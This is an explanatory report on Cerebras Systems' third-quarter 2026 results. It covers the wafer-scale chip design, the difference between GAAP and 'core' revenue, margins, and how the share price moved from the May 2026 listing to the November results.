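# Cerebras's third-quarter 2026 results and the 17% jump in its stock

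## What Cerebras sells and how its accounts work

Cerebras Systems, founded in 2016 and based in Sunnyvale, California, makes very large computer chips for artificial intelligence. It sells machines that contain those chips, and it also runs some itself and charges customers for the computing. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in May 2026. On 12 November 2026 it published its third-quarter results, and its shares traded about 17% higher that evening and early the next day.

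Cerebras has two lines of business and records their revenue in quite different ways. It also reports most of its figures twice, once under standard US accounting rules and once under its own definitions.

### One chip from a whole wafer

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut it into separate chips. The printing equipment limits a single chip to roughly 850 square millimeters. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and wires 84 neighboring blocks together across the lines where a saw would otherwise cut. The resulting processor, the wafer-scale engine, measures 46,225 square millimeters, about the size of a dinner plate. Every wafer has flaws that would ordinarily ruin a chip this large, so Cerebras makes the processing cores very small and includes spares. The current chip has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active, according to *Cerebras*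 (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a technical study from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

So large a chip is useful because of how AI models use memory. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and a language model does it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest case, the machine has to move every weight from memory to the processing cores for each token. Since each token depends on the one before, the machine cannot generate the whole answer at once. The speed of the answer therefore depends mainly on how fast data can travel between memory and cores.

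In the prospectus for its listing, Cerebras (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, all of which must move from memory to the processor for every token. Nvidia's B200, a leading graphics processor (GPU), keeps most of its data in separate memory chips beside the processor and can fetch about 8 terabytes a second from them. Reading all the weights once therefore takes 17.5 milliseconds, which limits a single B200 to about 57 tokens a second for one user. The wafer-scale engine has its memory on the same silicon as its cores and can move 21,000 terabytes a second, 2,625 times as much.

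Actual speeds differ by far less than that, because operators split a model across several GPUs and because other delays also affect speed. In Cerebras's comparison from April 2026, its own service ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, at 2,457 tokens a second, against 164 for the fastest of four other cloud services. The company's claim to be "up to 15 times faster" comes from this result. On GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, Cerebras was a little under four times as fast, at 1,735 tokens a second against 458.

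The design limits memory capacity. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, while a recent Nvidia GPU package holds 288. Even the 70-billion-weight model does not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras has to divide it among four. The links between wafers carry only 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of what one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs has for exchanging data with its neighbors. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer some of the model's layers, so that only small intermediate results have to cross the links, but each crossing adds a delay. Long conversations leave less room for the weights, because the model's working record of the text so far (the "KV cache") takes up part of the same 44 gigabytes.

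Xie and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that all this makes it hard for Cerebras to serve large models economically, although they thought newer ways of compressing the working record might make the wafer attractive even for models with more than a trillion weights. Kansal (2026), in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*, likewise considered it an open question whether the design stays efficient as models grow. In its August 2026 results release, Cerebras (2026) reported support for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's frontier models, at 750 tokens a second, so the wafers can evidently serve a leading model quickly. The speed figure doesn't show how many wafers that takes or at what cost, and both affect profit.

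### Reading the prompt and generating the output

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the machine reads the user's prompt. It has the whole text from the start, so it can process all the words in parallel, and each weight it fetches from memory serves many words at once. This stage needs a lot of calculation but little memory speed. The second stage, decode, is the token-by-token generation described above, and its speed depends almost entirely on memory speed. Decode usually accounts for most of the user's wait.

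Because these stages have such different needs, they can be split between machines. In disaggregated inference, one machine reads the prompt and builds the working record, then sends the record over a network to a second machine, which generates the output. The wafer suits the second job because its memory is very fast. Reading prompts is a poor use of it because, as Xie and colleagues point out, it doesn't have much calculating power for its area of silicon.

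Cerebras has agreed with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to pair its machines with Amazon's Trainium3 chips in this way. AMD, a maker of GPUs, has also announced a joint product with Cerebras. Cerebras expects about five times as many tokens from the same amount of equipment. In August it planned to have the AMD version in production in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to bring the Amazon version to customers in the first quarter of 2027, so the fivefold gain was still a forecast. The slow link onto the wafer is an obvious concern, because the working record has to come in through it, which can take several milliseconds. If the gain holds up, Cerebras could sell considerably more output from each wafer it makes.

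### Selling machines and selling computing

Cerebras puts each wafer-scale engine into a cabinet-sized system with its own power supply and cooling, currently the CS-3, and links several systems into larger installations. Some customers want the machines on their own premises, usually for security or control. They place a purchase order and pay on delivery or acceptance, and Cerebras records the whole price as hardware revenue when control of the machine passes to the customer. Hardware revenue is therefore uneven, because if a large shipment slips by a week at the end of a quarter, all of its revenue moves into the next one.

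In the cloud business, Cerebras keeps the machines and charges for their use. Small customers mostly pay for the tokens they consume. Large ones reserve capacity for a fixed term, generally under "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige them to pay whether or not they use it. In both cases, Cerebras records the revenue over the period of service. It reports this revenue under "cloud and other services", which also includes software support for machines it has sold, the running of customers' own installations, and custom work on models. A hardware sale therefore usually adds a small amount of revenue to the cloud line for years afterwards.

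Cerebras spends money on cloud capacity long before it can charge for it, because it first has to lease a data center, secure electricity, and build and install the machines. In 2025 it spent $382.7 million on property and equipment, mainly systems for its cloud, and took in $151.6 million of revenue from cloud and other services. A signed contract adds nothing to revenue until the capacity is running, so revenue over the next few quarters depends more on how quickly data centers open than on how quickly new orders arrive. A fast-growing cloud business also tends to look less profitable than a stable one, as Cerebras warned investors in its prospectus, because rent and start-up costs begin before the fees.

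### From GAAP revenue to core revenue

Companies listed in the United States must report under GAAP, short for generally accepted accounting principles. They may publish adjusted figures alongside, provided that they show how the two connect. Cerebras calls its adjusted figures "core". For revenue, the connection is a single line:

**core revenue = GAAP revenue − pass-through revenue + customer-warrant amortization**

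Pass-through revenue is the simpler of the two adjustments. Under its contract with OpenAI, Cerebras incurs data center costs, such as rent, power and security, and bills OpenAI for them. Under GAAP, the amount billed counts as revenue and the amount spent counts as a cost, which increases revenue but adds almost no profit. The core figures exclude both amounts. This adjustment is mostly reasonable, but the core figures still include the rent Cerebras pays for its own account.

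The warrants are more contentious. Cerebras has granted customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, in connection with large contracts. According to a note on share counts in Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for the first quarter, that price is nominal for some of the warrants, so a customer who exercises one gets shares for almost nothing. Accountants treat something of value that a seller gives a buyer as a reduction in the price. Cerebras therefore estimates what the warrant is worth, records that value as an asset, and deducts it from revenue gradually, in proportion to the revenue from the related contract. This deduction, called amortization, will continue until October 2031 for the warrants on the balance sheet at the end of March 2026.

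In an invented example, a customer orders $1,000 of computing and receives a warrant worth $150. In the first quarter, Cerebras delivers a tenth of the computing. The customer pays $100 in cash for it and reimburses $8 of rent and power. Cerebras subtracts a tenth of the warrant's value, $15, from revenue. GAAP revenue is $100 + $8 − $15 = $93, although the customer has paid $108. Core revenue is $93 − $8 + $15 = $100, the invoiced price of the computing.

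Cerebras's main argument for the add-back is that no cash leaves the company, because the customer pays the invoice in full. The company also argues that the size of the deduction reflects a valuation of its shares and the timing depends on when customers choose to take delivery, and that neither is related to how much computing it sold or what that computing cost to provide. The add-back also makes it easier to compare sales with the year before. The deductions began only in 2026, so the change in GAAP revenue from the previous year reflects both the change in sales and the new deductions.

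However, the customer in the example could have asked for a $15 discount instead of a warrant. Revenue from the computing would then have been $85 under both GAAP and the core definition. When Cerebras gives the same discount in shares, core revenue is $100, but existing shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller part of the company once the customer exercises the warrant. Xie and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could end up with as much as 12% of Cerebras, counting all the shares that the company might have to issue. Core revenue therefore seems a fair measure of how much Cerebras sells, though it seems to overstate what the company earns from those sales.

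There is a similar debate about stock-based compensation, the shares and options that employees receive as part of their pay. GAAP treats the estimated value of these awards as an expense, spread over the time in which employees earn them. Cerebras excludes this expense from its core figures because it uses no cash and because many comparable companies exclude it too. The listing is another reason, because some awards could vest only after such an event, and in May 2026 this put a charge for years of past work into a single quarter. But employees who received no shares would presumably want higher salaries, which would count as an expense under either definition. Cerebras also excludes the employer payroll tax triggered by the listing, even though it pays that tax in cash.

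Cerebras tells investors to use the core figures as a supplement to GAAP and cautions that other companies may calculate similar measures differently. Cerebras can also change its own definitions. The May prospectus contained only two adjusted measures, for operating loss and net loss, and neither changed revenue.

### Margins, backlog and forecasts

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what the company sold. For Cerebras, that cost is mainly the materials in its machines and the running of its data centers. The core and GAAP versions can differ widely. If the $100 of computing in the example costs $60 to provide, core gross margin is 40%. Under GAAP, the $8 of reimbursed expenses raises costs to $68 against revenue of $93, which leaves $25, or 27%. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research, sales and administration expenses, but before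 interest and tax. It is negative when the company spends more on its operations than it takes in. The gap between the GAAP and core versions can be much wider for operating margin, because these additional expenses include most of the stock-based compensation.

Remaining performance obligations, often called the backlog, are revenue under signed contracts that the company has not yet recognized, including money that customers have paid in advance. This GAAP figure is not directly comparable with core revenue. For the OpenAI contract, it includes pass-through costs on the first 250 megawatts of computing capacity but not on the rest, according to Cerebras' *Form 10-Q*. The customer can also ask for later delivery, which delays the revenue.

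Guidance is a company's own published forecast of its results. Cerebras gives its guidance in core terms, with no GAAP equivalent, because it considers the excluded items too hard to predict. Consensus is the average of outside analysts' forecasts, compiled by data firms such as LSEG and Visible Alpha. Investors compare results with both, and a share price can fall after good results if analysts had expected better. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that the analysts who follow it have had little experience with the company, which may make their forecasts less accurate. The same caution applies to any newly listed company.

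## From the May listing to the eve of the report

Cerebras went public in May 2026 at $185 a share. By the last close before its third-quarter results, on 12 November, the shares had fallen 47% to $97.75. The company had published two quarterly reports since the listing, with core revenue up 92% from a year earlier in the first and 103% in the second. The shares fell after both reports but did not drop below the offer price until the start of October.

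### The offering

Before a listing, a company's banks usually announce a price range, collect orders from investors and then set a final price. Cerebras raised its range during the sale and still priced the shares above it, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) gave the expected range as $150 to $160. At $185 each, the 30 million shares on offer raised about $5.5 billion. The banks also bought another 4.5 million shares under an option, which they used in full. Cerebras (2026) put the total at about $6.38 billion when it announced that the sale had closed, and its later reports round this to $6.4 billion. The banks kept about $150 million of it as their discount and commission.

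Trading began on 14 May at $350, 89% above the offer price. Parameter (2026) put the day's peak near $385.85, and TIKR's *Cerebras Stock Drops 11% on First Earnings Report Since IPO* still listed $386 as the record in June. The shares closed the first day at $311.07, 68% above the offer price, valuing the company at $67 billion. They fell 10% the next day and ended the week at $279.72, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Shares Fall Back After Whirlwind IPO Debut*. That price still valued the company at well over 100 times its 2025 revenue of $510 million. Cerebras had reported a profit for 2025, but most of it came from a one-time accounting gain.

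Cerebras sold its shares at $185 each in the offering. It would have raised about $4.3 billion more at the first day's closing price, so in May the offer price seemed too low. But by November, investors who had bought at that price and held had lost almost half their money, and those who had paid the opening price of $350 had lost 72%.

The later fall in the share price did not reduce the company's cash. At the end of June it held $8.6 billion in cash, restricted cash and short-term investments. Besides the offering, it had borrowed $1 billion from OpenAI in January and raised $1 billion from private investors in February. A low share price does make it more expensive to raise money by selling more shares, and it reduces the value of employees' awards and customers' warrants.

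The 34.5 million shares in the May offering were only roughly 16% of Cerebras's total, which was about 215 million based on a value of $67 billion at $311.07 a share. Founders, employees and earlier investors owned most of the rest and had to wait before they could sell. So for the first months, trading in a small fraction of the shares determined the price of all of them.

### June: higher sales and a lower margin forecast

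Cerebras published its first quarterly report as a listed company on 23 June. It reported core revenue of $191.3 million for January to March (Cerebras, 2026). Core cloud revenue grew 167% to $79.8 million, and core hardware revenue grew 60% to $111.6 million. GAAP revenue was slightly higher, at $193.4 million, because pass-through revenue exceeded the $2.1 million deduction for customer warrants. Core gross margin was 47%, and the core operating loss was $3.5 million.

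Revenue also beat analysts' average forecast of $181.2 million, according to *Cerebras' first earnings report since IPO shows big demand* (2026), a note on the market news site Briefing.com. The shares still fell, from $227.34 at the close before the report to $201.44 that evening, a drop of 11%. Before the market opened the next morning, they were down about 14%, as Cherian (2026) reported for Reuters in *Cerebras sinks 14% as full-year margin forecast disappoints*. That morning they reached their lowest price since the listing.

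The forecasts explain the timing. For the second quarter, Cerebras expected core revenue of about $194 million, 88% more than a year earlier but only 1% more than in the first quarter. It expected core gross margin to fall from 47% to between 36% and 38%, and core operating margin from −2% to about −31%.

Much of the expected fall in gross margin came from Cerebras's decision to rent machines back from a customer. Cerebras had signed contracts for more cloud computing than its running machines could supply, and it had too few data centers to house more machines. Asked on the June conference call what was holding back growth, chief executive Andrew Feldman ruled out demand and supply and answered, "The constraint is data centers." An existing customer already had Cerebras systems installed and powered, so Cerebras chose to rent some of them to serve its own cloud customers until its new sites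 opened. Finance chief Bob Komin did not name the customer in his prepared remarks, but two analysts on the call took it to be G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that was one of Cerebras's largest buyers.

Renting back machines it has sold is an expensive way for Cerebras to supply computing. When it keeps a machine for its own cloud, its cost is what it spent on building the machine, spread over several years, plus space and electricity. When it rents one back, it pays an owner who bought the machine at a price that included Cerebras's profit and who presumably wants a return. Cerebras can also record revenue from the same machine twice, first when it delivers the hardware and later when it sells cloud computing on it, with the rent counted as a cost.

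Komin estimated that the rentals would take 10 to 15 percentage points off core cloud margin, which had been 53% in the first quarter, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). He expected the effect to last for the rest of 2026 and kept the company's long-term target of about 60% for overall gross margin.

The forecast was also lower because Cerebras was losing the extra payments it had received on some hardware for meeting a performance target. As those payments ended, Komin expected hardware margin to return from 42% to the low 30s. He also expected hardware revenue to decline for a few quarters because most new machines would go into Cerebras's own cloud, which slows reported revenue even when demand is strong.

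After the shares fell, Feldman said investors had misunderstood the outlook. The analysts' forecasts give him some support. According to Cherian, they had expected a gross margin of 29.58% for 2026, while Cerebras forecast 38% to 41%. They had also expected revenue of $824.8 million for the year, according to The Next Web, while the company forecast $855 million to $865 million. Morgan Stanley's analyst said on the call that the margins were better than he had modeled. Komin attributed this to higher prices and to rental terms that were cheaper than the company had first assumed. So analysts had evidently allowed for the rentals before the report, and Morgan Stanley raised its share price target from $250 to $273 afterwards.

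An investor could understand the outlook and still sell. Cerebras was forecasting several quarters of larger losses, and its assurance that they would be temporary depended on data centers that had yet to open. The forecast margin was far below those of Nvidia, in the mid-70s percent, and AMD, in the mid-50s. Cherian also said that enthusiasm for AI shares was cooling as investors worried about how much companies were spending on AI infrastructure. That probably added to the fall, but the shares dropped within hours of the margin forecast, so the forecast is the better-documented cause.

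### August: a good quarter under one set of rules

Cerebras published its second report on 12 August, having beaten its own forecast on every core measure. Core revenue was $209.9 million, and core cloud revenue was $127.7 million, nearly four times the figure a year earlier. The company also raised its forecasts for the year.

| Core figures | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
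| First quarter, result | $191.3 million | 47% | −2% |
| Second quarter, June forecast | about $194 million | 36% to 38% | −32% to −30% |
| Second quarter, result | $209.9 million | 41% | −16% |
| Third quarter, August forecast | $214–216 million | 38% to 40% | −25% to −23% |
| Full year 2026, June forecast | $855–865 million | 38% to 41% | −32% to −28% |
| Full year 2026, August forecast | $880–890 million | 41% to 43% | −19% to −17% |

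Komin told analysts in August that the rentals had reduced the company's overall core gross margin by about five points. Cloud made up about 60% of core revenue, so this equals about eight points of cloud margin, slightly less than the 10 to 15 he had forecast in June. Hardware margin also held up, at 39%.

The same quarter looked much worse under GAAP, with revenue of $180.1 million, up 74%, and a gross margin of 14%. The customer warrants accounted for about three quarters of the gap between GAAP and core gross profit, and stock-based compensation accounted for nearly all the rest. The deduction for the warrants had jumped from $2.1 million in the first quarter to $44.3 million in the second.

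Whether hardware sales grew depends on how the warrants are treated. Core hardware revenue rose from $70.3 million to $82.1 million, while GAAP hardware revenue fell to $54.1 million. If a warrant is seen as a discount paid in shares, Cerebras gave back about a third of the price of its machines that quarter. GAAP gross margin on hardware was 1.8%. More deductions were to come, since the value of customer warrants on the balance sheet and not yet deducted from revenue had risen in three months from $516 million to $1.13 billion.

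The GAAP net loss was $450.5 million, up from $14.0 million in the first quarter. Stock-based compensation accounted for $377.0 million of the loss, mostly through a one-time charge tied to the listing. It also required cash payments that the core figures leave out. In the first half of 2026, Cerebras paid $416.7 million in taxes withheld on employees' shares in connection with the listing and an earlier share buyback from staff, almost all of it in the second quarter. The payments equaled about 7% of what the company received from the offering.

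The comparison with the year before is misleading in the other direction. Cerebras reported a profit of $309.5 million for the second quarter of 2025 only because it gained $363.3 million when an old obligation to issue shares ended. The core net loss, which shrank from $40.5 million to $6.9 million over the same year, is a better guide to how the business is doing.

Rooprai and Cherney (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors*, that the shares fell 16% in after-hours trading. They attributed the fall to revenue of $180.1 million, below the $194.2 million that analysts had expected according to LSEG. That comparison probably mixes two measures. In June, Cerebras had forecast core revenue of about $194.0 million, almost exactly the consensus, which suggests that most analysts were forecasting core revenue. Cerebras's core revenue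 was nearly $16 million above the consensus. The miss came from the warrant deduction, which Cerebras does not include in its forecasts and which had been negligible three months earlier.

Some investors may have reacted to a headline about missed revenue, while others may have decided that the deduction was a real and fast-growing cost. The share price alone does not distinguish between these reactions. The shares had also risen 11.6% in regular trading that day, before the results came out, so a 16% drop from there left them only about 6% below the previous day's close. Webull's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS) Stock Sinks As Revenue Growth Meets Deepening Losses* later put the fall at 11.9%, so buyers seem to have returned after reading the accounts.

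The August forecasts gave investors another reason for caution. Cerebras forecast third-quarter revenue of $214 million to $216 million, only 2% or 3% above the second quarter. To reach the middle of its full-year range, it would then need about $269 million in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, and that depended on new data centers opening on time. Komin also said the company planned to more than triple revenue in 2027.

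Management expected gross margin to fall again before recovering. In June, an analyst asked whether the second quarter would be the low point, and Komin answered that the forecasts already included the expected rental costs. By August, management was describing the third quarter as the low point, although at a higher margin than it had first forecast for the second. Webull also mentioned a securities investigation connected with the rentals. The term can refer to a regulator's inquiry, but American law firms also use it when seeking shareholders willing to sue, so on its own it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

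### Autumn: below the offer price

After the August fall, the shares still traded at around $220 or more. By the start of October they were below $185, and investors who had bought in the offering and held on were losing money for the first time. Cerebras published no quarterly report in this period, so the reasons for the decline are harder to establish than in June and August.

According to a report that autumn, OpenAI was running the Ultrafast mode of its model GPT-6.1 Sol on Nvidia chips. Cerebras had presented speed as the one thing its rivals could not match, and its contract with OpenAI, worth more than $20 billion, was the main reason to expect rapid growth. If Nvidia's chips were fast enough for Ultrafast mode, OpenAI might need Cerebras less in future. This was plausible because Nvidia had licensed technology from Groq, another maker of fast inference chips, and Rooprai and Cherney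 had described Nvidia in August as a growing competitor in this market.

The report does not show that OpenAI was leaving Cerebras. Investors already knew that OpenAI bought from others, because Cerebras's management had told them in June that OpenAI's models ran on hardware from two suppliers. OpenAI had also committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing over several years, and running one product on Nvidia chips does not cancel that. The news mattered more for what OpenAI might order beyond the contract. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the news helped push the shares below $185.

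Cerebras's fall in September seems to have been due mostly to factors specific to the company rather than a general retreat from AI chip shares. Nvidia's shares did not peak until October, and by then Cerebras had already lost all its gains since the offering.

The decline then became much steeper. The shares closed at $164.17 on 9 October and fell to a new low of between $152 and $156 the following Monday, according to *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Sets New 12-Month Low* (Byerly, 2026). On 22 October they fell more than 5% in early trading, bringing the loss since the listing to 40%, according to *AI芯片公司Cerebras盘初跌超5%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Measured from the offer price, a 40% loss puts the shares at about $111, more than a quarter below their price that Monday, eight trading days earlier.

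On 14 October, in the middle of those eight days, insiders became free to sell a block of their shares. People who own shares before a listing normally sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for 180 days, which keeps too many shares from reaching the market at once while trading is still new. Cerebras's *Investor FAQs* confirm that its lock-up released some of these shares in stages before the 180 days were over. About 180 million shares had been outside the offering, more than five times as many as in it, so even a modest release could add substantially to the number on sale.

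The release is a plausible cause of the October fall, since more shares for sale would tend to lower the price and its timing fits better than that of the other candidates. But the rules for the releases had been in the prospectus since May, so investors who expected insiders to sell could have sold before them. Part of the effect would then have come earlier, perhaps during the slide at the start of the month. Measuring the rest would require knowing how many shares insiders sold around the release, and nobody has shown how much of the fall it explains.

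By late October, shares of the large technology companies were falling too. On the morning of the 22nd, Meta was down more than 6% and Amazon more than 3%, 每日经济新闻 reported. Both are among the heaviest spenders on AI data centers, and the worry about that spending that Reuters had noted in June persisted. On 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, technology shares dropped again in what The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* called an "election-driven" sell-off. According to the newsletter, Cerebras shares had already fallen sharply before that day, hurting both employees who had kept their shares and investors who had bought in May.

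Cerebras shares fell in these weeks to their lowest price since the listing. They then gained 12.7% between the closes on 6 and 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). That took them from about $90 to about $102. Nvidia, which had an interim chief executive by 13 November, lost 6.9% over the same days and ended them 29% below its October peak. EconoTimes gave no cause for either movement. Perhaps some investors were moving money from Nvidia to a smaller rival, or were buying ahead of the Cerebras results.

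The standard 180-day lock-up, counted from the 13 May prospectus, ended around 9 November, and the shares rose around that date. This suggests that fear of insider selling was no longer the main thing holding the price down. Many of the insiders who wanted to sell may already have done so in the earlier staged releases.

On 12 November the shares fell about 4% to close at $97.75, three quarters below their record of 14 May. Cerebras was worth about $21 billion, based on the share count implied by the first day's trading, which was still about 24 times the core revenue it had forecast for 2026.

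## The third quarter: revenue, margins and profit

Cerebras published its results for July to September after the market closed on 12 November. Core revenue was $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and GAAP revenue was $210.8 million, up 55%. The company made a core profit of $29.8 million, its first since the listing, and a GAAP net loss of $161.2 million.

All the growth came from the cloud business, while machine sales fell. Cerebras still lost money on operations under both sets of rules. Its core profit came from other income, most likely interest on the cash it raised in May.

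### How $210.8 million becomes $230.9 million

Cerebras deducted $36.4 million from its GAAP revenue for customer warrants, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Adding that back gives $247.2 million. Core revenue also leaves out pass-through revenue, which must therefore have been about $16.3 million:

**$210.8 million − $16.3 million + $36.4 million = $230.9 million**

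Pass-through revenue arises only in the cloud business, while the warrants reduce revenue in both business lines. The 2025 figures need only one column because neither adjustment applied that year.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026, GAAP | Change | Third quarter 2026, core | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $96.8 million | $68.9 million | −29% | $86.0 million | −11% |
| Cloud and other services | about $38.9 million | $141.9 million | +265% | $144.9 million | about +273% |
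| Total | about $135.7 million | $210.8 million | +55% | $230.9 million | +70% |

Cerebras's core revenue beat the analysts' consensus of $214.7 million by $16.2 million, or 7.5%. Core revenue is the right figure to compare because, as in August, the consensus matched the company's own forecast of core revenue. 24/7 Wall St. reported a narrow miss because it used the GAAP figure. Cerebras had beaten the August consensus by nearly the same amount, and the shares fell that time, so third-quarter revenue alone is a weak explanation for the jump in November.

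Cerebras gave back part of its prices in warrants, which the table shows as the gap between core and GAAP revenue. For hardware, the gap was $17.1 million, or 20% of the machines' invoiced price, down from 34% in the second quarter. For cloud, it was $19.3 million, or 13% of core cloud revenue, about the same share as before. The hardware discount probably shrank because customers with warrants bought a smaller share of the machines.

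The smaller deduction is unlikely to last. At the end of June, Cerebras classed $167.8 million of its customer warrants as a current asset, meaning it expected to deduct that amount from revenue over the following 12 months. That is about $42 million a quarter, somewhat more than the third-quarter figure. It expected to deduct another $960.6 million after that. GAAP revenue will therefore remain below what Cerebras invoices for its machines and computing, and the gap will probably be wider in later years.

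### Cloud growth and falling machine sales

The headline *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) is misleading, because Cerebras's hardware revenue fell from a year earlier, whichever measure one uses. Core cloud revenue rose by about $106 million and core hardware revenue fell by about $11 million, so cloud accounted for more than the whole increase. Customers were mostly paying to use Cerebras's chips in data centers it operates.

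This growth requires heavy spending in advance. Cerebras spent $548.9 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Depreciation and amortization, which spreads such spending over the assets' lives, rose from $5.6 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $24.4 million a year later.

24/7 Wall St. said management had engineered a structural shift from one-time hardware sales to recurring cloud contracts. That fairly describes the growth in cloud revenue, and finance chief Bob Komin had forecast in June that hardware revenue would fall.

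It is less clear that hardware sales are in lasting decline. Hardware revenue was unusually high in the third quarter of 2025, at $96.8 million, after about $70 million in each of the previous two quarters. Over the first nine months of 2026, core hardware revenue was $279.7 million, up 18% from the same months of 2025. GAAP hardware revenue fell about 1% from a year earlier, and the warrants account for the difference between the two measures. Management said on the August conference call that shipment dates and the start of large cloud installations can shift the revenue mix considerably from quarter to quarter, so it pays more attention to total core revenue.

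Hardware also explains why Cerebras beat the forecasts. Analysts had expected $64.6 million of core hardware revenue, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a news item from a Chinese business outlet. The actual figure was $21.4 million higher, more than the $16.2 million by which total revenue beat the consensus. If the same analysts made both forecasts, they must have expected about $150 million from the cloud, and Cerebras fell about $5 million short of that. The average forecast for a single revenue line often comes from fewer analysts than the average for the total, so the shortfall may not be real, but there is no sign that cloud revenue was higher than expected.

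Chief executive Andrew Feldman argued on the November call that long waits and higher prices for GPUs gave Cerebras an opportunity, particularly in hardware sales. The third-quarter figures are consistent with this, since core hardware revenue rose 5% from the second quarter although analysts had expected a sharp fall. But one quarter is weak evidence because hardware revenue varies so much from quarter to quarter.

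### Slower annual growth

The three quarters of 2026 compare as follows. The core gross margin for the third quarter is an estimate, explained below.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million |
| Core revenue, growth from a year earlier | 92% | 103% | 70% |
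| Core hardware revenue | $111.6 million | $82.1 million | $86.0 million |
| Core cloud revenue | $79.8 million | $127.7 million | $144.9 million |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | roughly 36% to 41% |
| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |

Annual growth in core revenue slowed from 103% in the second quarter of 2026 to 70% in the third, mainly because the year-earlier figure was higher. Revenue rose 31% between the second and third quarters of 2025, largely because of strong hardware sales. The year-over-year increase in dollars fell much less sharply, from about $107 million in the second quarter of 2026 to about $95 million in the third.

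Quarter-over-quarter growth avoids this problem. Core revenue grew about 10% in both the second and third quarters. At that rate it would grow 46% in a year, so the annual figure of 70% reflected some faster growth in late 2025 and early 2026. Cloud revenue growth slowed, from $47.9 million between the first and second quarters to $17.2 million between the second and third. Cloud revenue depends on when new data center capacity opens, so a slow quarter may be a poor measure of demand, but more of the promised growth now has to come in later quarters.

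GAAP revenue fell 7% in the second quarter and then rose 17% in the third, while the amount Cerebras invoiced for machines and computing rose steadily. Much of the movement in GAAP revenue came from the warrant deduction, which jumped in the second quarter and then declined.

### Gross margin: little sign of improvement

第一财经 reported that the GAAP gross margin of 20% was far below the average forecast of 35.7%, but most of the analysts were probably forecasting the core gross margin. Their average was a little below the 38% to 40% that Cerebras had forecast for its core margin, and far above the 14% it had just reported under GAAP. A few GAAP forecasts may have pulled the average down.

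The core gross margin can be roughly estimated from the GAAP accounts. A GAAP margin of 20% on revenue of $210.8 million is a gross profit of about $42 million. Adding back the $36.4 million deducted for warrants and subtracting the very small profit on pass-through billing gives about $78 million, or 34% of core revenue.

Core gross profit also leaves out stock-based compensation for employees whose pay counts as a direct cost of what the company sells. These employees accounted for about 10% of stock-based compensation in the first quarter and 4% in the second. If their third-quarter share was between those two, excluding their compensation would add $6 million to $15 million to core gross profit. The core gross margin would then be about 36% to 41%, close to the company's forecast and probably no better than the second quarter's 41%.

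Nearly all of the six-point rise in GAAP gross margin since the second quarter came from a smaller warrant deduction. With the warrants added back to both revenue and gross profit, the margin was 31% in the second quarter and 32% in the third, so the GAAP rise isn't good evidence that Cerebras had become more efficient.

This fits what management said in August, when it called the third quarter the low point for gross margin. The cloud margin had improved greatly while the hardware margin was under pressure, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a report from China's Securities Times (证券时报).

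The warrants explain part of the pressure on hardware margins, because they lower the revenue from each machine but not the cost of building it. If the core hardware margin was 32% in the third quarter, in line with Komin's June forecast, the machines cost about $58 million to build and deliver. On GAAP hardware revenue of $68.9 million, that cost would leave a margin of only about 15%.

### Operating margin: better than forecast

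Cerebras beat its forecast more clearly on core operating margin, which was −14% against a forecast of −25% to −23%. The middle of that forecast implied a core operating loss of about $52 million, while the actual loss was $32 million or $33 million.

Higher revenue explains some of this improvement, but lower spending seems to explain more. GAAP operating expenses were $266.2 million, including most of the $155.1 million of stock-based compensation. Excluding that portion, core operating expenses were roughly $117 million to $127 million, compared with about $135 million implied by the company's August forecasts. Cerebras therefore spent about $9 million to $18 million less than it had planned, out of a total improvement of about $19 million.

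That could be good cost control, or Cerebras could have hired people and started projects later than it intended. If it was a delay, the expense would arrive in a later quarter, and investors should expect less of the better margin to continue. Core operating expenses were $118.8 million in the second quarter, so they hardly grew in the third if the true figure is at the lower end of the range. Spending would normally rise quickly at a company that plans to triple its revenue.

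The GAAP operating loss was about $224 million, slightly more than the quarter's revenue. It was less than half the second-quarter loss of $477.2 million, which included the one-time charge tied to the listing.

### A loss of 67 cents or a profit of 12 cents

Cerebras reported a GAAP loss of 67 cents a share and a core profit of 12 cents a share. Analysts had expected a loss of 14 cents. 24/7 Wall St. compared the forecast with the GAAP loss and called the result a "big EPS miss" (earnings per share). Wheatley made the same comparison but warned that the two figures were not directly comparable because of accounting differences. He also described the 67 cents as a loss before stock-based compensation, but the figure includes that expense.

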